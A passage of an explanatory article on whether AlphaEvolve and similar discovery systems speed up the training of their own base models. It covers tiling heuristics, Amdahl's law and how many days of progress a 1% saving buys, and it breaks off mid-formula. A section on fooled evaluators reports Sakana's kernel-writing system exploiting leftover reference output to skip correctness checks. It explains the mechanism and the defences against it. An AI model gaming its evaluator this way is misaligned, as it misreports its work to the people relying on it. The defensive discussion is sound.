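# AI discovery systems that speed up the training of their own models

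## What a closed loop is and what its four links are

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind program that uses Gemini, Google's family of large language models, to search for better computer code. According to the company's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the program found a way to speed up one heavy calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, so Gemini helped cut its own total training time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve is a discovery system, a program that uses a language model (its base model) to propose code or algorithms, tests the proposals automatically and builds on the best. Sometimes a discovery system is part of a closed loop, in which one of its findings is used in training a later base model and that model then powers the system.

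### Training, kernels and evaluators

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model on trillions of tokens, compare its predictions with the actual next tokens, and slightly adjust the parameters to improve the predictions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text at the end of this stage, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning comes later, usually after a shorter stage in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The model attempts tasks such as programming exercises, a test or another model grades each attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make highly graded attempts more likely.

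Most of the arithmetic in both stages is matrix multiplication. A layer of the model keeps its parameters in a matrix W with k rows and n columns. The software stacks the current numbers for m tokens into a second matrix, X, and computes the product XW, which takes mkn multiplications and about as many additions, or about two operations per parameter per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters requires two more products of the same size, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers spread this work over thousands of specialised chips, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which have circuits built to multiply blocks of numbers.

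A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy operation on such a chip. The main difficulty in matrix multiplication is that the chip's fastest memory cannot hold two large matrices, so the kernel cuts them into blocks, loads a few, multiplies them and fetches the next. For two n-by-n matrices and blocks of side b, the amount of arithmetic does not depend on b, but the chip has to fetch about 2n³/b numbers. Doubling b halves that number, as long as the blocks still fit in the fastest memory. The best choice of blocks depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices, so engineers write a tiling heuristic, a rule that picks the blocks for any given shape. AlphaEvolve's 1% came from a better tiling heuristic.

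The evaluator is the automatic test that scores each proposal. For a tiling heuristic, it can run the kernel on a chip and time it. The *AlphaEvolve* white paper (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) defines the evaluator as a user-supplied function that turns a proposed solution into one or more numbers to maximise. The rest of the system is an evolutionary search over programs. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the language model alters some of the better programs found so far, and the evaluator provides the measure of fitness.

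During such a search, the collection of programs improves, but the base model, such as Gemini, does not change, even if the search runs for months. The model can benefit from a finding only if it goes through several more steps outside the search.

### The four links

The first link is discovery, in which the system has to find code that beats what engineers already use. The advantage has to hold beyond the cases it searched on, since a rule tuned to a handful of matrix shapes may be slower on all the others. Much depends on how candidates are evaluated. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the signals that such systems learn from. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by tests and benchmarks, which the survey calls reliable but incomplete, then judgments by other models, and finally a model's own confidence. Speed is a good target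 for search because it can be timed directly, while there is no comparable way to measure whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

The second link is deployment in training. Engineers have to put the finding into the software that trains a successor to the base model. A benchmark record does not count, and a saving elsewhere in the company does not automatically count. For example, AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Some of that capacity may train Gemini, but some may serve web searches.

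Next, the saving has to produce a better or earlier successor. Suppose a training run takes 100 days and a faster kernel saves one of them. The developer can finish a day early, or train for the full 100 days and get about 1% more computation into the model. If it instead keeps the money or gives the chips to another project, the loop stops. The loop also stops if something other than training sets the release date. For example, finishing training a day early helps little if the model then waits three weeks for testing.

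For the last link, someone has to install the successor as the discovery system's base model, and the system has to find more, or find it sooner, as a result. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does better as the underlying language model improves, whereas FunSearch, its predecessor at Google DeepMind, got no benefit from larger models. Google could therefore have kept installing new models in FunSearch without closing a loop.

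A loop may satisfy all four conditions and still be feeble. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a way to think about its strength, in a mathematical model of AI research as a whole. The model has a recursive gain, *a*: how much a more capable AI would raise the productivity of the research that builds its successor, if nothing got in the way. Only a fraction χ of this gain survives the development process, and Burtsev calls that fraction operational closure. Against both works σ, the rate at which further progress gets harder as capability rises. The three combine into a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

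R = χa / σ

If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, while if R is below 1, the successive improvements shrink toward zero. With a hypothetical R of 0.2, an improvement of one unit leads to a further 0.2 units, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25 units. This loop is closed, but it adds only a quarter to the original improvement. Deployment and the making of a successor correspond roughly to χ, and the return to the discovery system corresponds roughly to *a*. Because χ and *a* are multiplied, a weak link anywhere weakens the whole loop.

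Burtsev shows that when R is above 1, more research effort speeds up growth only until the length of the development cycle becomes the limit. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve's feedback loops as "on the order of months" and the gains as "moderate".

### What people mean by self-improvement

Writers on AI use "self-improvement" for a loop in which an AI system helps train its successor, and for two other processes that work quite differently.

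One is an agent that rewrites its own code. An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it act, use tools and try again. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, modifies its own code and tests the changes on programming benchmarks. It changes what Chen and colleagues call the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model, and leaves the model itself frozen. These changes can follow one another quickly because nobody has to train a new model, but the frozen model limits how much they can achieve. They can also be harder to make than one might expect. In a benchmark that Chen and colleagues cite, agents were given skills, which are written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. Skills written by humans raised the agents' pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

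The harness matters for discovery systems too. Chen and colleagues describe studies in which success depended heavily on how the system divided its budget between many shallow attempts and fewer deep ones, and on how it handled failed tests, regardless of the model's ability. In another case, a better search design made up for a smaller model. They caution against crediting the gains to the model itself. If AlphaEvolve finds more this year than last, the reason could be the search code around Gemini.

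People also apply the word to single improvements that don't feed back into the system that produced them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the system's uses, reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models (the transformer is the design behind most language models). That gain is much larger than a 1% saving, and it is valuable to Klarna. But AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, and training Klarna's model faster does not improve Gemini, so the gain contributes nothing to the loop.

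Chen and colleagues propose a taxonomy to clarify the vocabulary. One of its axes is what the system improves. They sort the papers into four categories, and another 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety.

| Category | What improves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment-time self-evolution | Outputs, the harness, or parameters adjusted during use | 393 |
| Training-time self-iteration | The model's parameters, through data or rewards it generates itself | 340 |
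| Self-evaluation | The evaluator | 318 |
| Auto Research | The research process, including the discovery of algorithms | 139 |

The other axis Chen and colleagues use is the degree of loop closure, meaning who checks the improvements. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal scores the changes while people audit the results and control deployment. In what they call a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

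They put AlphaEvolve under Auto Research and call it the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development. Its kernel work fits the middle position on the other axis, since the kernels are timed on a chip but people choose the problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls under deployment-time self-evolution, and a model that learns from its own answers falls under training-time self-iteration. Training-time self-iteration also changes a successor's parameters, but it does so through the content of the training data, whereas a better kernel makes the same training faster.

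The grid does not show whether an improvement can feed back into the system that found it. AlphaEvolve's work for Klarna and its work on Gemini's kernel would fall in the same cell, because the same system made the same kind of improvement under the same sort of supervision. Yet only the Gemini kernel can feed back into AlphaEvolve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, that the grid cannot record how a system moves from one kind of improvement to another. The four links track where a finding goes after its discovery, and all four can hold even when people are involved at every step. Burtsev likewise argues that operational closure can be high with plenty of human participation, provided that people evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

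### Self-applied gain and independent progress

Even if a discovery system gets better every year with each new base model, the loop may not be working. The base model also improves through independent progress, meaning progress the discovery system did not contribute to, such as more chips, better data and human research. In 2025, Google DeepMind expected AlphaEvolve to improve alongside language models in general, especially as they got better at coding, which would have been a reasonable expectation even if AlphaEvolve had never optimized a kernel.

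The self-applied gain is the part of the improvement that exists only because the system's own earlier findings went into training its model. It equals Y − Y₀, where Y is what the system achieves with its new base model and Y₀ is what it would have achieved with the model the developer would have had without those findings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system made 100 useful discoveries last year and 150 this year, and would have made 149 this year if its earlier findings had not gone into training. Then 49 of the 50 extra discoveries come from independent progress and one comes from the loop. In real cases, nobody can observe Y₀.

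Even the choice of Y₀ is unclear, because Google's engineers would have kept working without AlphaEvolve. They already had a tiling heuristic, and Novikov and colleagues say that optimising such a kernel used to take several months of dedicated engineering. The engineers might have found something as good a few months later, in which case the loop's contribution is a head start of that length, or they might have been busy with other things and never looked.

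Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. In his model, extra computing power or research effort can make capability grow faster without changing R, and a loop with R only slightly above 1 can at first look like ordinary acceleration. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (a separate survey from Chen and colleagues', with the same main title), also argues that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement. Wen finds systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but the studies do not yet show self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

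This difference matters when a developer credits its progress to AI. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and enhance their successors, which covers far more than a discovery system's findings. For example, an engineer who fixes a bug with Gemini's help speeds up the next Gemini without using AlphaEvolve. Kavukcuoglu could therefore be right even if AlphaEvolve's self-applied gain were close to zero. In that case, freezing AlphaEvolve's findings would barely slow new Gemini releases, though a shortage of chips might slow them a great deal.

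## How AlphaEvolve found faster code for training Gemini

In a May 2025 white paper, Novikov and colleagues explain AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search step by step and describe four improvements it produced in Google's computing systems. One of these, a tiling heuristic, directly sped up Gemini's training.

### The search cycle

To set up a search, a user supplies a working program and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. These blocks can start out crude, for example as a one-line function that always returns the same number. The rest of the program stays fixed. The user also writes the evaluator, typically as a Python function. AlphaEvolve keeps the programs it has tested in a database, together with their scores, and repeats the following cycle:

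1. It picks one program from the database as the parent and several others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions on how to propose a change. The user can add background material such as equations or research papers.
3. A Gemini model answers with an edit, which lists the exact lines to remove from the parent and the new lines to put in their place.
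4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, and the evaluator runs and scores the resulting program.
5. The new program joins the database, where a later cycle may pick it as a parent.

The 2025 version used two models to write the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered quickly, so AlphaEvolve could try more ideas per hour, while Gemini 2.0 Pro was slower but occasionally made a much better suggestion. Gemini could also write some of the instructions in the prompt, and AlphaEvolve evolved those instructions in a separate database.

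If AlphaEvolve always chose the highest-scoring program as the parent, it would soon be making small variations on a single idea. To avoid this, its database uses ideas from two older methods in evolutionary computing. One sorts programs into categories and keeps the best in each, even if a program in another category scores higher. The other evolves several populations separately and occasionally exchanges programs between them. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often improves the results on the one measure the user cares about, perhaps because programs that do well on different measures give Gemini a wider range of ideas to work from.

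Evaluating candidate programs takes much of the computing time. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of samples from its language model, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and its tests can run for hours on many AI chips at once. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing time on a single candidate. To avoid wasting that time, a user can arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so that a program reaches the harder ones only if it does well on the easier ones. AlphaEvolve could not have worked on Gemini's kernels without this additional computing power, because the only sure way to measure a kernel's speed on a TPU is to run it on one.

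AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training by changing how a kernel divides up matrices, without changing the arithmetic. The speedup did not come from AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result, a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Volker Strassen's work of 1969. AlphaEvolve found that method by making 15 edits to a program that searches for such methods. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubts that it has much practical value, because it involves complex multiplications even when the matrices contain only real numbers. Each complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the number of real multiplications needed for real matrices could be anywhere from 50 to 144.

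### Choosing tiles for Gemini's kernel

Gemini runs on JAX, a Google library for numerical computing, and engineers write its specialised kernels in Pallas, an extension of JAX. A matrix kernel works on blocks called tiles.

Suppose the kernel multiplies a matrix A, with m rows and n columns, by a matrix B, with n rows and p columns. It cuts A into tiles of M by N and B into tiles of N by P, and it builds up the result in tiles of M by P. If the tiles divide the matrices evenly, the kernel has to fetch all of A p/P times and all of B m/M times, which comes to

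mnp × (1/M + 1/P)

numbers in total. As with square blocks, larger tiles mean less traffic, but all three, with MN + NP + MP numbers between them, have to fit in the chip's fastest memory. Fast kernels usually need even more room, because they fetch the next tiles while they multiply the current ones.

Real matrices often don't divide evenly into tiles, which makes it hard to work out the best tiles with a formula. For example, with M = 256, a matrix of 1,024 rows fills exactly four tiles. A matrix of 1,040 rows needs a fifth tile that is almost empty, so the chip processes 1,280 rows and wastes 19% of its work. Tiles of 208 rows would divide the matrix evenly, but if the chip's multiplication unit handles rows in groups of 128, it will pad each tile to 256 rows anyway. With M = 128, the waste falls to 10%, but the kernel has to fetch B nine times instead of five. Which choice is faster depends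 on whether the chip spends more time waiting for data or multiplying.

The kernel's surroundings matter too. Novikov and colleagues mention the memory that neighbouring operations need, extra operations that engineers have merged into the kernel, and the details of the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip. To write a good heuristic, a person has to understand all of these and predict how they interact for shapes nobody has tried yet.

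Engineers can avoid the prediction by autotuning, which means timing many tile sizes for a given shape and keeping the fastest. According to *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (2020), a single kernel may have as many as 500,000 valid tile sizes. For each kernel, the researchers timed as many as they could in 30 minutes on 50 machines, or 25 machine-hours. Autotuning has to start again whenever someone changes the shape of a matrix, while a heuristic gives an immediate answer for any shape. Novikov and colleagues object to autotuning because these restarts interrupt research.

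They therefore had AlphaEvolve write the heuristic. First they automatically collected a set of realistic matrix shapes from the kernel's users and split the set in half. During the search, the evaluator ran the kernel on real TPUs, using the tiles that each candidate heuristic chose for the first half of the shapes. Heuristics with shorter running times scored better. The team kept the other half to test whether the heuristic also worked on shapes not used in the search.

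A candidate heuristic could not gain speed by making the kernel compute the wrong answer, because the kernel calculates the same product whatever tiles the heuristic picks, apart from tiny rounding differences when it adds the numbers in another order. Novikov and colleagues describe the kernel as correct by construction. A bad heuristic can only make the kernel slow or choose tiles that don't fit in memory, and the evaluator detects both.

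The 23% speedup is an average, measured against the existing expert-designed heuristic. Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, because this kernel accounts for only part of the training computation. Google has put AlphaEvolve's heuristic into production, which completes the first two of the four links, discovery and deployment.

### What the comparison leaves open

Novikov and colleagues report comparing the new heuristic only with the old one, not with autotuning, which would have been a harder test. If an autotuner tries every tile size for a shape, no heuristic can beat it on that shape, so the comparison would have shown how large a speedup was possible and how much of it AlphaEvolve had found.

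Evidence of what AlphaEvolve added to Gemini's training in particular would also have helped. The interruptions are a problem for researchers who try out one model design after another. But a long training run repeats the same operations for weeks, and a few hours of tuning beforehand would take very little time in comparison. Perhaps Google could have gotten most of the 1% saving that way. In that case AlphaEvolve mainly saved Google's engineers trouble, although it still deserves credit for a saving that Google had apparently not made.

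How much time AlphaEvolve saved is also uncertain. It finished the work in days. The white paper's figure for engineers is several months, but Novikov and colleagues put it at weeks in the accompanying announcement, which would make the time saved much shorter.

Novikov and colleagues also don't name the generation of Gemini that trained faster. In their abstract, they write that AlphaEvolve accelerated the training of "the LLM underpinning AlphaEvolve itself". This can be true of the Gemini family but not of one particular model, because Google had to train a model before using it in the search. The faster kernel can have helped only with later training. Gemini 2.5 is one candidate, since the white paper already cites it, but an outsider can't check whether the model that trained faster went on to power AlphaEvolve, as a closed loop requires.

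Davis found Google's gains impressive but wrote that the company had published too little for anyone to evaluate them in depth, and that he lacked the expertise to do so anyway. He asked the team to publish the human time, computing and number of attempts that went into each result, for failures as well as successes. The failure rate would help readers judge how far AI can keep speeding up its own training. If AlphaEvolve improved the first training kernel that Google tried, one could expect many more such savings, whereas one success in twenty attempts would suggest that easy gains are rare.

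### Google's other three results

The white paper's other infrastructure results are further from Gemini's training, and their headline numbers are easy to mistake for contributions to the loop.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain | Connection to Gemini's training |
|---|---|---|
| Tiling heuristic | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | Direct |
| Data centre scheduling | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Possible, if the recovered capacity goes to training |
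| TPU circuit | No figure | Only through later chips |
| Attention kernel | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster | None shown: the code runs finished models |

The scheduling result concerns Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine may run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, and those processors are then stranded, because no new job can use them. AlphaEvolve improved the heuristic that ranks the machines available for each job. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take up, and m the fraction of its free memory. The machine's score is

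−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg prefers higher scores. The last two terms favour machines on which c and m are about equal. For example, suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 free processors and 16 free gigabytes gets a score of −3. A machine with 4 free processors and 80 free gigabytes gets −5.8, even though it has more room, because the job would use up half of its processors but only a tenth of its memory.

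AlphaEvolve tested its heuristics in a simulator of Google's data centres that used historical records of jobs and machines. The team then checked the best heuristic on recent data that the search had not used and installed it across the data centres. The measured savings agreed with the simulation, which is stronger evidence than a simulated gain alone. But the heuristic balances ordinary processors against memory, while Gemini does its heaviest training work on TPUs, and Novikov and colleagues don't break down where the recovered 0.7% goes. An early version of AlphaEvolve found the heuristic, which had been in production for over a year by May 2025.

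For the circuit, AlphaEvolve edited the description of an arithmetic unit inside the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. It removed some unnecessary bits, TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. However, synthesis tools, which turn such a description into a detailed layout of logic gates, had independently found the same improvement. This is a rare case where we can see that the chip would have had the simpler circuit even without AlphaEvolve, so AlphaEvolve contributed almost nothing to any feedback loop here. At most, it found the improvement earlier in the design process.

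AlphaEvolve's largest percentage gain was in attention, the operation with which a transformer relates each token to the others. It edited code for FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention, after a compiler had already optimised it. People rarely edit such code by hand. But the code was for inference, which means running a finished model, in a transformer on graphics processing units (GPUs). Faster inference could in principle help an AI system speed up the training of its own models, since reinforcement learning and AlphaEvolve itself both run models to generate text. Novikov and colleagues don't name the transformer or report using this code for either purpose.

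### What Google has added since

In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. They quote Jeff Dean, then chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, who called one of its circuit designs "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the new chips. Dean gave no figure for the saving. Given the earlier case, it is also unclear whether the usual design tools would have found the design. If it does make TPUs more efficient, Gemini will benefit slowly, because a new chip often takes years to develop, whereas engineers can install a new tiling heuristic as soon as it passes its tests.

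According to the update, AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to drop from a cache, a job that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, a Google database, it reduced the extra data written to storage by 20%. Novikov and colleagues say it has also helped with components of neural networks and with synthetic training data, both of which could improve a language model. They give no numbers for these and no new figure for Gemini's training time.

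Google has also automated the writing of whole TPU kernels, not just the choice of tile sizes. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) describes a system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro plans a kernel and writes it in Pallas. The system then compiles and tests the kernel, autotunes the tile sizes with a systematic search, and measures where the time goes. Gemini uses these measurements to plan a better version.

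Researchers tested the system on 50 tasks. When they asked Gemini for 100 independent kernels per task, without feedback, it produced a working one for only 10 of the tasks. Five parallel runs of the full cycle produced working kernels for all 50, with an average speedup of 1.62 times over code from the standard compiler. Only 34 of the 50 kernels beat the compiler, and the average is somewhat inflated because it counts every slowdown as no change. On the eight tasks that also had kernels written by human experts, the system's kernels were 2.32 times as fast as the reference code and the experts' were 2.02 times as fast, which makes the system's about 15% faster.

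The eight tasks are production operators, but not from Gemini. *JAXBench* (Reddi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) takes its operators from a public library of models such as Llama and DeepSeek, and its human-written kernels from another public library. The result is good evidence for the discovery link with a newer Gemini as the base model, but a faster kernel for DeepSeek does not shorten Gemini's training unless Gemini has the same operation and Google's engineers install the kernel there.

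### When the evaluator can be fooled

A system that writes the whole kernel, rather than just the tiling heuristic, may change what the kernel computes, so the evaluator has to check the answers as well as the speed. Suppose one edit in a thousand gets past a weak check without doing the computation. A search of several thousand edits will probably include such an edit, and because the fake kernel appears extremely fast, the search will select it as a parent for later edits.

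Something like this happened to Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels for NVIDIA's GPUs, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over operations in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Novikov and colleagues later cited it as earlier work on optimising GPU code. Soon after the announcement, outside programmers ran some of the kernels and found that one reported to be much faster than PyTorch was slower. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

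Leftover data can cause such a flaw. An evaluator usually runs trusted reference code first to get the right answer for comparison. If that answer stays in memory after the reference code has finished, a new kernel may receive the same memory for its own output. The kernel can then do nothing, return what is already there, and pass the test in almost no time.

A false speedup of this kind stops the loop at the discovery step, because there is no faster kernel to deploy. If engineers install the kernel anyway, training may not get any faster. A kernel that returned wrong numbers without anyone noticing would be worse, because the successor model would be trained using faulty calculations.

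Even an evaluator without such flaws has to allow for some error, because a fast kernel often rounds differently from the reference code. For most tasks, Wang and colleagues accept an output y in place of the correct value r if

|y − r| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |r|

This tolerance is sensible for outputs around 1, where it allows an error of 2%. But if all the correct outputs in a test were smaller than 0.01, a kernel that always returned zero would pass. The test inputs therefore have to produce outputs large enough that wrong answers fail. For the attention kernel, Novikov and colleagues tested the code on random inputs and also had human experts confirm that the final version was correct for every possible input. Expert confirmation gives a stronger guarantee than random testing, but it takes expert time for each kernel.

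Developers now also try to keep the evaluator out of the system's reach. Wang and colleagues create the tests before the search begins and then freeze them, so the kernel-writing agents cannot make them easier. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the instructions forbid kernel-writing agents to open or read the evaluation code, and an agent that does so forfeits its attempt. The agents don't run the evaluator either, because a separate part of the system times the kernel after the agent has stopped.

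Timing needs similar care, because a GPU's clock speed may change between runs, and when a kernel runs several times in a row, its data may already be in a cache. *KernelArc* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's benchmark SOL-ExecBench fixes the clock speed, empties the cache and tests each kernel on several input shapes. A score of 1 represents the limit of the hardware, so a higher score would show at once that something had gone wrong, whereas a reported speedup of 100 times can just sound impressive.

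These precautions matter to more people now that AlphaEvolve is a commercial product. According to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026), any Google Cloud customer can run it on their own code, using an evaluator they write and run on their own machines. Customers who write the evaluator carelessly can get false speedups.

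Reliable evaluation also takes time, and this can limit the whole search. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) describes a system that ran over a thousand agents at once to write kernels for SOL-ExecBench, with checks outside the language model to decide which kernels were correct. How far the search could scale depended on how quickly it could get reliable measurements, not on the number of agents. A single fix to the way the evaluation restarted made measurements 3.6 times as frequent. In such a system, a new base model that only proposed kernels faster would make little difference, but one that proposed better kernels could still get more out of each measurement.

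## What a faster kernel is worth in training time and model progress

AlphaEvolve's tiling heuristic made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster but shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. The gap follows from computer architect Gene Amdahl's 1967 rule that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes.

### From kernel speed to training time

Suppose training takes a time T, a kernel accounts for a share f of it, and engineers make the kernel k times as fast. Everything else still takes (1 − f)T, while the kernel now takes fT/k instead of fT. The fraction of the total time saved is therefore

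s = f(1 − 1/k)

If a kernel takes up 20% of training time, doubling its speed cuts the total by 10%. Even an infinitely fast version would cut it by only 20%, because the other 80% would remain.

Novikov and colleagues don't give f for the Gemini kernel, but we can calculate it from the numbers they do give. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times as much work per second, then k = 1.23 and, with s = 0.01, f is about 5.3%. If it means a 23% cut in running time, then 1/k = 0.77 and f is about 4.3%. The announcement by Google DeepMind (2025) fits either meaning. Even a kernel that took no time at all would have saved Gemini only about 4% to 5% of its training time.

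That 5% is rough. A reported saving of 1% could be from 0.5% to 1.5% before rounding, which puts f between 2.7% and 8%. The 23% is also an average, and training uses some matrix shapes far more than others. If the most heavily used shapes gained only 10%, the kernel would have to take up 11% of training to explain the saving. And if the kernel sometimes runs while the chip is waiting for data from other chips, speeding it up at those moments saves no time. So f measures the time the kernel adds to the total, which may be less than the time it spends running.

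Each further speedup of the same kernel saves less training time. If the kernel takes up 5.3% of training time, a second 23% speedup would save 0.8% of the original total and a third would save 0.7%. Total savings could never exceed 5.3%. To save 10% of training time by speeding up each kernel by 23%, AlphaEvolve would have to improve kernels that together take up 53% of that time.

### The same model sooner, or a better model

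A new tiling heuristic does not by itself make Gemini more capable, because the kernel still computes the same products. If Google trained the same model on the same tokens with the old heuristic and again with the new one, both runs would produce essentially the same model, but the second would take 1% less time.

In an equal-time comparison, both runs use the same chips for the same number of days. The run with the new heuristic completes 1/0.99 times as much training, or about 1% more. A run that would have trained on 10 trillion tokens can train on another 100 billion, which makes the model slightly better.

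Google can use the saved time to finish training early or to train for longer, but it can't use the same hours for both. It could also give the time to its researchers, whose experiments may use the same kernel. They could then run about one more experiment for every hundred, which would help Gemini only if they learned something useful from it.

### How many days of progress 1% buys

We can judge the size of a 1% saving by asking how long ordinary research would take to provide the same benefit. To compare the two, we can use effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Better algorithms or data raise efficiency, so a model reaches the same capability with fewer operations. A faster kernel raises training compute, because the same chips perform more operations per day.

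If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it improves by g to the power t in t years. Setting this equal to the 1/0.99 that the kernel provides gives

t = ln(1/0.99) / ln g

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g is about 6. The formula then gives 0.0056 years. By this measure, using AlphaEvolve's saving to train Gemini for longer is worth about two days of the field's usual progress in efficiency.

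Ho and colleagues got their estimate in three steps. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. Then they fitted the equation

score = a × ln(training compute) + b

where b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To find a, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe, so differences in their scores should come from compute. The average was a = 0.168. Finally, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, which means that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

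The weak point is a, which depends on only 12 models. The estimate is 4 times a year with the Llama 2 family alone and 20 with Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50.

By their equation, 1% more compute raises a model's score by 0.0017. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56, over 300 times as large. Ho and colleagues also relate the score to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. For a model that can handle 100-minute tasks, the extra compute would add less than 40 seconds to that length.

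The leading models' scores have been rising by 0.55 a year from all causes, including larger training runs. At that pace, a rise of 0.0017 takes about one day, so the saving is worth about one day of overall progress, or two days of progress in efficiency alone.

Newer estimates of g vary widely. Epoch AI, where Ho works, later published a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. This guess also covers post-training, the stages after pretraining, for which there is little public data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60, based on how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less compute. A LessWrong commenter objected that this result depends largely on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which were easy to match with less compute because their developers had used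 a lot of it to make up for inefficient methods.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments and found much slower progress. They trained small models on combinations of public recipes and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 44-fold improvement in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

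| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Progress equal to a 1% saving |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (small public models) | 5.8 days |
| 6 times (benchmark scores) | 2.0 days |
| 10 times (best guess with post-training) | 1.6 days |
| 60 times (fastest catch-up estimate) | 0.9 days |

The value of the saving changes much less than the estimates of g do, because the formula uses the logarithm of g. Raising g from 6 to 60 only cuts the value from two days to just under one.

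There is some reason to doubt the slow end, because Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, while the earlier 100-billion-parameter example takes 600,000 times as many. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations do little for small models and much more for large ones. Experiments on small models may therefore miss much of the progress that matters for Gemini.

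The figure in days also shrinks when progress speeds up. According to AP (2026), an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This finding describes one company's overall pace rather than its efficiency. If Google's pace had also doubled, a 1% saving would now be worth half as many days to it.

### The effect on pretraining loss

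Pretraining loss gives another view of the same 1%. A scaling law describes how the loss L falls as developers use more compute F. A common form is

L = E + B × F^(−α)

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and B and α are constants that researchers fit to their training runs. With an illustrative α of 0.05, 1% more compute shrinks the second term by only 0.05%. If that term were 0.5, the loss would fall by 0.00025. Two runs that differ only in their random starting values could easily differ by more than that, so Google would have trouble even detecting the improvement in a single run.

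In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the published losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.00025 would have taken about four days at the earlier pace and takes about 14 hours at the later one. These comparisons are rough because the loss depends on the test text and Gemini may follow a different curve.

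Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If Google spent the saved time on reinforcement learning, Gemini could therefore become a better programmer, and perhaps a better base model for AlphaEvolve, without any change in its pretraining loss.

### Whether the search pays for itself

A search for a faster kernel uses chips that could have been training models. Suppose AlphaEvolve tests N candidates, each of which takes h chip-hours to evaluate. If the search succeeds, it saves a fraction s of each later training run, and each run takes H chip-hours. With a probability p of success and R runs that use the result, the search breaks even when

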